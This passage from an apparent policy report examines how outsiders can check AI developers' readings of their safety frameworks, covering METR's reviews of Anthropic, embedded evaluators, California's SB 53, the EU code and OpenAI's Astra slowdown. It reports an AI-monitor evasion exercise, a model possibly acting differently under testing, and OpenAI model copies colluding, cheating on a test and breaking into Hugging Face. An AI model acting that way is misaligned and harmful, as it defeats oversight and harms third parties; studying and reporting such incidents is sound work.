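Google DeepMind chooses its alert thresholds in advance, which could make its findings easier to check. Outsiders can use the thresholds if the company publishes them with the model's scores and keeps the old threshold on record whenever it changes one.

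### How much the frameworks let anyone check

Sometimes a developer can't show its reasoning clearly because its framework doesn't say enough. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The table's last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

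| Area | What the framework should do | Median score | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Say who decides, who challenges them and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Specify safeguards in advance and verify that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Look for known and unknown dangers, and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Say how much risk is acceptable and turn that into measurable limits | 17% | 39% |
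| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying what its competitors already do. Copying would help least with risk analysis, the area that matters most for checking a finding. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. It is hard to say which test result would change a finding if the company hasn't decided how much risk is too much.

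The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Anthropic ranked first and still had problems with its staff survey. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with one can say exactly why.

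### Rationalizing and secrecy

A company that has already decided to release a model can write a long, polished defense of the decision. It could fill in all six parts of the rubric in an afternoon, and readers might trust the result more than a bare assertion. Length doesn't guarantee candor, since Zhu found that developers' longer accounts of their revisions were hardly more complete than the short ones.

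The hardest part of the reasoning for a company to rationalize is its statement of what result would have changed the finding, provided it published that statement before the test. A company that published a threshold of 15 points in March will struggle to explain away a result of 18 points in June. If it had waited until June to choose the threshold, it could have set it just above the model's score.

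A weak argument is also easier to refute when it is in writing. Critics could question Anthropic's follow-up conversations because the company disclosed in its system card that five employees first answered differently. Outsiders should be careful not to think worse of a company that publishes a flawed argument than of one that publishes none.

Anthropic says it removes text from its risk reports for reasons of legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Public safety is a good reason to hide the steps of a dangerous biology task, but hardly ever a reason to hide which clause the company applied or how it interpreted it. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge, because competitors would like to know how fast a company's research is moving. Still, Anthropic could have told the public in August that its private estimate was close to two without revealing much to competitors.

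Withholding evidence can also weaken a developer's own case. METR found that unpublished material about Opus 4.6, including examples of its mistakes, added meaningful evidence that the risk was low. Readers of the public report had to rely mainly on the survey.

If a test plan is too sensitive to publish, the company can publish a digital fingerprint of it before running the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document, and changing even one word of the plan would change the code. The company can later show the plan to a vetted reviewer, who recalculates the code and confirms that the company chose its threshold before it saw the score.

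## Who outside the company can test the reading?

An outside laboratory spends two weeks trying to get weapons advice from the invented company's model and fails. The company publishes the result and sells the model to its 200 pharmaceutical customers. The laboratory learned something useful about the model, but nobody asked it to consider whether selling to 200 customers counts as a "release", and its tests can't answer that question.

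Most outside work on AI safety consists of tests like the one METR (2026) reported in June. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. The test is good evidence about a safeguard, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's policy requires the safeguard to do.

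METR also reviews Anthropic's arguments, checking whether the evidence in a risk report supports the conclusion. Developers hardly ever ask an outsider to check their reading of a clause, although this review would take the least work. The reviewer needs only the framework, its earlier versions and a written statement of the reading. Anthropic wrote such a statement in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, where it acknowledged "multiple ways to reasonably interpret" its standard for resisting misuse and set out its own interpretation. An outside lawyer could have assessed that interpretation in a few days without seeing confidential information.

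### What makes a reviewer independent?

A developer usually chooses its own reviewer, which can make a favorable review much less informative. Suppose each of five experts has a 90% chance of accepting a sound reading and a 30% chance of accepting a poor one, and that they judge independently. If the company picks one at random, approval is three times as likely for a sound reading as for a poor one. But if it privately asks all five and hires one who agrees, it will find a supporter for a poor reading 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), and for a sound one nearly always. Approval is then only 1.2 times as likely for a sound reading, so it should barely change outsiders' minds.

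Funding matters for a similar reason. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding such work. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in whether they trust the models.

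Good access can't make up for a lack of independence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to assess the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Mythos 5 may have caught real mistakes, but it wasn't independent, because Anthropic had trained it and the report was partly about it.

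Who sets the question also matters. If the invented company asks only whether its model gives novices substantial help, the reviewer may never consider the word "release". Reviewers need to be able to publish any disagreement, and ideally they finish before the company decides, because withdrawing a model is much harder than delaying one.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly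 redacted.

Anthropic doesn't have to seek outside review until it has decided that a model is over the threshold. If it reads the threshold too leniently, it also avoids the review that might have exposed the mistake. When the rule first appeared, Williams and Freund called the conditions narrow and wrote that in the meantime Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". In April 2026, Anthropic added another route by allowing the Trust to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

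Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold. The announcement was about the company's research as a whole and not a particular model, which makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic could argue that it has no "highly capable" model yet and so owes no review. But the policy defines the threshold partly by the pace of AI progress, which isn't a property of any one model, so the reading that Anthropic does owe a review is at least as good. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic could say before then which reading it will follow.

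Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests and the ways such tests mislead. They can't be teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice and needs the Trust's approval.

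Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. That lets biologists review the biology, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument. Reviewers can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

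The timing makes external review a weaker check, because reviewers receive the report after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic asks its reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is strong, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how to reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions. Anthropic doesn't ask them whether it has interpreted its policy correctly. The yearly outside compliance review doesn't cover interpretation either, only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A reviewer can raise a problem of interpretation, but someone with 30 days and a list of other questions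 may not get to it. Anthropic could fix this by also asking reviewers whether the policy's wording supports the way the report applies each threshold.

### What METR's reviews found

METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The next year, METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. For this review, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

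METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized when Anthropic was testing it and behaved differently, so its good results might not carry over to ordinary use. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own, and relied mainly on a small survey of employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

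Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to another. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. But staff had checked those tasks, which looked no more worrying than the rest, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor partly for that reason. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out side tasks had flaws and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

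METR could also check the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. It judged that publishing them wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but it had two minor complaints. Anthropic had removed one passage as intellectual property when it was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside.

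METR's review of Anthropic's finding on automated research shows how late an outside opinion can come. METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR published two versions of its review. One covers Anthropic's report as it stood in late April, and the other assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted survey answer and restore the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, so leaving the word out slightly overstated the result. In the updated version, METR has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and an appendix explains the problems METR removed from the review. METR recommends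 the original version because it covers the report as METR received it.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive details from this review and a general right to veto publication, but it used neither. A veto makes a missing review hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing worth publishing or the company blocked it. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never come out. Any developer that insists on a veto could give its reviewer the same permission.

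METR came closer to testing a reading in November, when it compared the wording of the automated-research threshold with Anthropic's estimates for its July models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. This is a clear improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked the whole review.

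Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is understaffed, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it would be checking. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the standards for financial auditors.

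Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. The charge of bias is harder to assess. METR has publicly corrected Anthropic's survey count and called its evidence inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But friendship could still affect finer judgments. METR labels a problem "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion, and it didn't use that label in either of its Opus 4.6 reviews because outside evidence supported the conclusions. A less friendly reviewer might have labelled Anthropic's argument critical and treated that evidence separately. Amodei has proposed including embedded evaluators in federal legislation. A law that guaranteed their access would answer the objection about authority but not the one about social ties.

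### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI leaves outside advice optional in its regulatory document, writing that it "may solicit" input from external experts, for instance when a model approaches a new level of risk. In September 2026, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Later that month OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish. This delay is sensible if an assessor finds a way to steal a model, because a thief could use the information. The same delay would be hard to justify for a finding that OpenAI misread a clause, because publishing it would not help a thief.

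In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organizations that would send staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI could detect it. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

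Many safety researchers told reporters that the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but agreed that the program did not give them employee-level access. OpenAI measured itself against an easier promise, saying it was living up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this claim plausible but pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

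Google DeepMind also uses outside testers. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from companies including Apollo. In early 2026, Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested internal models and made its own case about the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, rather than starting from a company's argument. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts, explains that the companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This gave METR unusual freedom to choose what to examine, but it didn't examine how Google or any other company read its own framework.

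| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6 and automated research, spring 2026 | Private evidence and answers to questions | Redactions and a general veto, neither of which Anthropic used | After release |
| Formal review under Anthropic's policy | The full report, except for legal redactions | Confidential information only | After executives approve the report |
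| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Some redactions, no veto | Continuous |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Scoped, for six people over four months | Apollo can describe its conditions and limits | During training, testing and internal use |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October denying the allegations, and that OpenAI responded the next day.

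OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't give details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

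Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared and what the rules were. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have been authorized to talk to METR and still have told it something OpenAI had forbidden him to share. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the assessors who arrived in November will learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI's new protocols cover discussions with employees, and the company could reduce the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share with an assessor.

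California protects some AI safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of its AI law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but private evaluators such as METR aren't among the listed recipients.

### What a watchdog can see

The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's models or staff when it accused the company of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. It compared the framework with the system card, and much of its case rested on a note in which OpenAI had raised the problem. Public texts contain nearly all the evidence an outsider needs to judge an interpretation. A watchdog can use them to check what a clause says, whether the company used a word differently before, when it first stated a reading, and whether its published scores fit its claims.

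A watchdog is much less able to judge a determination. Midas could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was probably autonomous, but it couldn't run the model on OpenAI's internal tests or ask the Safety Advisory Group what it had considered. A watchdog also can't spot a problem that the company never mentions. METR can see the private evidence but has usually had a different question to answer. If a developer published each disputed reading in a short memo, watchdogs could argue about the wording while an embedded evaluator checked the facts.

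### What California's law does with an ambiguous clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must not make any "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

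The law makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception.

Suppose the invented company sells its model without outside testing and announces that it has complied with its framework. The attorney general sues, and a judge decides that "release" covered those sales.

| What the company thought | Did it break its framework? | Does the exception protect its announcement? |
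|---|---|---|
| It believed its reading, and the reading was reasonable | Yes | Yes |
| It believed its reading, but the reading was unreasonable | Yes | No |
| It didn't believe its reading, though other people reasonably might | Yes | No |

An honest and reasonable mistake about an ambiguous clause therefore excuses what the company said but not what it did. In practice the difference may be smaller, because judges are often reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, and an honest mistake could count as a less severe violation. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

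A judge deciding what was reasonable would probably look at much of the evidence an outsider uses. If the company had called a trial with fifty hospitals a "release" the year before, it would struggle to defend its new definition. OpenAI would be in a better position over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a careful person could read the autonomy clause the way it did. The exception might then protect OpenAI's public claim of compliance, but it would be no defense to the charge that the company broke the framework.

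The exception also gives companies some incentive to draft vaguely, because a less precise clause has more reasonable readings and so lets a company safely make more claims of compliance.

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and of each update within five business days of confirming it. They keep a changelog and assess at least once a year whether they have followed the framework. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

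The public sees much less than the regulator, because the code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that helps manage the risk. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller European document. If OpenAI and the AI Office disagreed about a clause in the full text, outsiders might not know its wording.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model without the developer's invitation, which METR needs. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

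### Two documents, and which one binds

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and the framework doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. Anthropic says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it "to address every obligation we face".

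These are reasonable motives, and if every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. But the separation also means the best-known promises are not the ones California can most easily enforce. The state requires a developer to comply with its published "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework therefore probably doesn't violate that duty.

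OpenAI has left some doubt about whether its Frontier Governance Framework incorporates part of its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes the appendix part of the binding text. OpenAI could reply that it was only pointing to further reading, which seems the more natural interpretation of a reference for "additional detail".

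SB 53 still covers voluntary policies in part, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. A company may violate this rule by falsely announcing that it followed its voluntary policy, if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic and the good-faith exception doesn't apply. Breaking the policy and saying nothing may not violate the rule.

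Anyone accusing a company of breaking the law should first check that the promise it allegedly broke is in the compliance document. If the promise isn't there, the accusation may still be serious, but it is mainly about whether the company can be trusted.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have publicly penalized a developer for breaking its own framework. The California attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The lack of public penalties doesn't mean that every developer has complied, because the California law is less than a year old, the Commission has been able to issue fines for only four months, and either authority could be investigating in private.

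The California penalty may be too small to change much by itself. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation with Accenture. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine, through lost customers and trouble with other regulators. It would also be the first binding decision by an independent outsider about what a framework means.

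Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their commitments and say whether each one made the commitment stronger or weaker. This would make enforcement easier, because the attorney general could check each entry against the old and new texts, and a missing entry would itself be a violation. Legislators would have to define "material", perhaps using the features Zhu coded, such as who must act and what triggers the duty. The extra work for companies would be modest, since they know what they edited.

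That duty would make it harder to pass off a revision as a clarification, but it wouldn't affect a company that reinterprets its framework without changing the text. The invented company changed nothing in its framework when it decided that "release" meant a public launch. To cover that case, the law would also have to require a developer to publish any new interpretation before using it to skip a safeguard.

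## Does a reading that costs the developer deserve more trust?

Most disputes about safety policies start when a developer reads one leniently. In August 2026, OpenAI read its own policy strictly and slowed work on Astra, an upcoming model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When a company gives up time and money to follow its policy, that suggests it means what it says, but the evidence is weaker if the company would have given them up anyway or gets most of them back.

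### A promise to stop until a standard exists

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical cyber capability in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single person or group with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

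OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After that, OpenAI can continue only with those safeguards in place.

The standard didn't exist when OpenAI made the promise. Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that the company hadn't yet figured out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Without a standard in place, OpenAI had a lot of control over how long any halt would last, because it could write one quickly or take a year.

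### The July incident

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of the model, which the company had meant to keep apart, left each other messages, pooled what they found and reached the internet. The copies were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the copies discussed, 93% were among those 198.

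Several critics thought the internal model had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" a model that met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought it met them on a plain reading, since it had worked on its own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this model wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain the threshold in much more detail.

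Johnston also pointed out the best argument on the other side. The framework mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the model used may not have included the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's later account doesn't settle this. The models did gain full control of at least one Hugging Face server, but partly by using login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, which takes less skill than finding an equally severe unknown flaw.

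But the wording about severity applies only to the first route to Critical, and the critics have a better case under the second. The models were given only a test to solve, and they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves and worked out how to get in. OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face wasn't a "hardened" target or that the strategy wasn't "novel". Either reply would have shown outsiders how OpenAI read the clause.

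OpenAI gave neither. It didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and a spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was ongoing. That was a fair reason in July, but when OpenAI summarized its findings on 26 August, it still didn't say how the internal model rated under the framework.

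OpenAI does not seem to have published a rating for that model since. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High, but it is unclear whether that covers the July model, a research prototype. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it can't have rated the July model Critical before then. Having no plans to release the model doesn't explain the missing rating, because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans".

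OpenAI treated the July model more strictly than it later treated Astra. According to its technical report, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model, and of any models derived from it, on 25 July. The promise would have required this if the model was Critical. But OpenAI didn't connect the shutdown to the threshold, so the shutdown set no precedent for reading the clause. Few companies would have kept running a model that had just broken into another business, whatever their policies required.

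### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI found a similar problem with Astra, before any public incident involving that model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, the night before, it had concluded it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI told Axios it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework requires. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

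| Date, 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What it held back | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run | Some Astra training and tests, and smaller runs |
| 28 August | No new finding | Some small experimental runs | The largest run, which it restarted |
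| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Advanced cyber abilities, for most users | Public release |

The largest run was for future versions of Astra. On 18 August, Sam Altman called it "a good time to slow down", and OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as The Next Web reported. By 28 August the run had resumed. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it within two days, so there was little left to halt when it made a firm finding.

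### Did the pauses keep the promise?

If the promise applies only after a firm finding, OpenAI did not have to halt anything until 1 September and did more than it had to in August. But OpenAI itself had presented the slowdown as required by the framework, and under its regulatory document, "cannot rule out" is also enough, so it is fair to hold the company to its own stricter reading.

On that reading, OpenAI had to stop developing Astra on 7 August unless it had already specified Critical safeguards, but it paused only the work that failed its new controls. OpenAI could argue that the controls it listed that day, such as isolated testing environments, encryption and extra monitoring, were the specification. But they were mostly general headings, and it is hard to say what would count as failing them. On 18 August, OpenAI described more detailed requirements, which it had defined over the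 weeks since the July incident. Some may have been ready by 7 August and others not.

The post of 1 September came closest to setting a public Critical standard. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards at length and reports that the company's leadership found them sufficient for release, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. That decision drew on an internal Safeguards Report, parts of which OpenAI keeps secret because they could help attackers. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so a precise version may exist inside the company.

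OpenAI therefore has a plausible defense, and it seems to have served the promise's purpose by keeping Astra out of environments it considered unsafe. But most people who read "halt further development" would expect development of the model to stop, and some continued throughout August.

A new version of the framework could define what a halt means. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document and would involve outside organizations, but it doesn't appear to have published the new version as of early December. It rated the two smaller GPT-6 models it released on 22 September under the existing thresholds, and its November article on managing frontier risk didn't replace the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this. The company had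 expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Astra has now been on sale for three months.

### What did it cost?

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The individual costs are easier to judge than the total.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some for Astra. It says it paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems, so the pause might have happened even if Astra had been clearly below the threshold. Axios reports that OpenAI described its measures as more than a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI names both the breach and Astra as reasons for the slowdown, and outsiders can't tell how much of it each caused.

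Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the model use that OpenAI monitors, not to the cost of all its computing, so The Next Web overstates it as "a fifth of the machine". If monitored use hypothetically made up 30% of the company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also benefits from the monitoring. In July, its models took over part of its research systems, and the company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

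Testing for jailbreaks was cheaper. OpenAI counted about 200,000 hours on a standard type of AI chip for one part of this work, though the count leaves out some of the computing. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $400,000, which is very little for a company of its size.

Restricting Astra may have cost OpenAI more in lost business. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version fully completed only 2.4% of requests to write a program demonstrating a security flaw, compared with 92% for the version available to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. Some of the harm falls on customers, who may be slower to fix their own systems.

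Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long it delayed Astra, because it had given no earlier release date. The model came out 27 days after the company announced its doubts. OpenAI had also said that it would release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. That was good publicity for OpenAI's caution, and saying that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities.

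### A strict rating that OpenAI could have avoided

OpenAI's handling of the test results is better evidence of sincerity than the pauses are. Its experts asked Astra to attack widely used, well-defended software without giving it any ideas. Astra found new flaws in a browser and broke through the browser's defenses in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts had Astra attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

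Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical and published Irregular's results, though it could have quoted Irregular to argue that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. Outsiders can rarely observe a company passing up a respectable lenient reading.

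That rating was easy to give by September, however, because the safeguards were ready and the release was two days away. Rating the July model Critical would have been much more awkward, because OpenAI would have been admitting that it had developed and tested a Critical model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI used a strict reading where this affected what it did next, but it published no reading for the July model. This doesn't prove that it avoided the question deliberately, but it limits how much credit the Astra rating deserves.

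OpenAI may also have had reason to look closely at Astra sooner. On 19 July, another unreleased model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using keys and code that the earlier intruders had left behind. OpenAI stresses that this model had different later training, and reusing someone else's keys doesn't show that a model can find new flaws. Still, the company had a warning about the family 19 days before it announced its doubts.

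### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model could help enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need these protections, but it said it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Because the policy set this strict rule, Anthropic had discretion only in judging what its tests showed. It could probably have argued that inconclusive results were good enough, so the decision deserves some credit.

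The decision was also manageable for Anthropic, which had been preparing the protections since at least October 2024 and could put them in place and sell the model on the same day. Its change to the insider rule eight days earlier had also made the security standard easier to meet. A threshold that required safeguards nobody could yet build would have been a much harder test of the company's sincerity, but Anthropic removed most of its promise to pause before it faced such a threshold.

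### Admitting a failure

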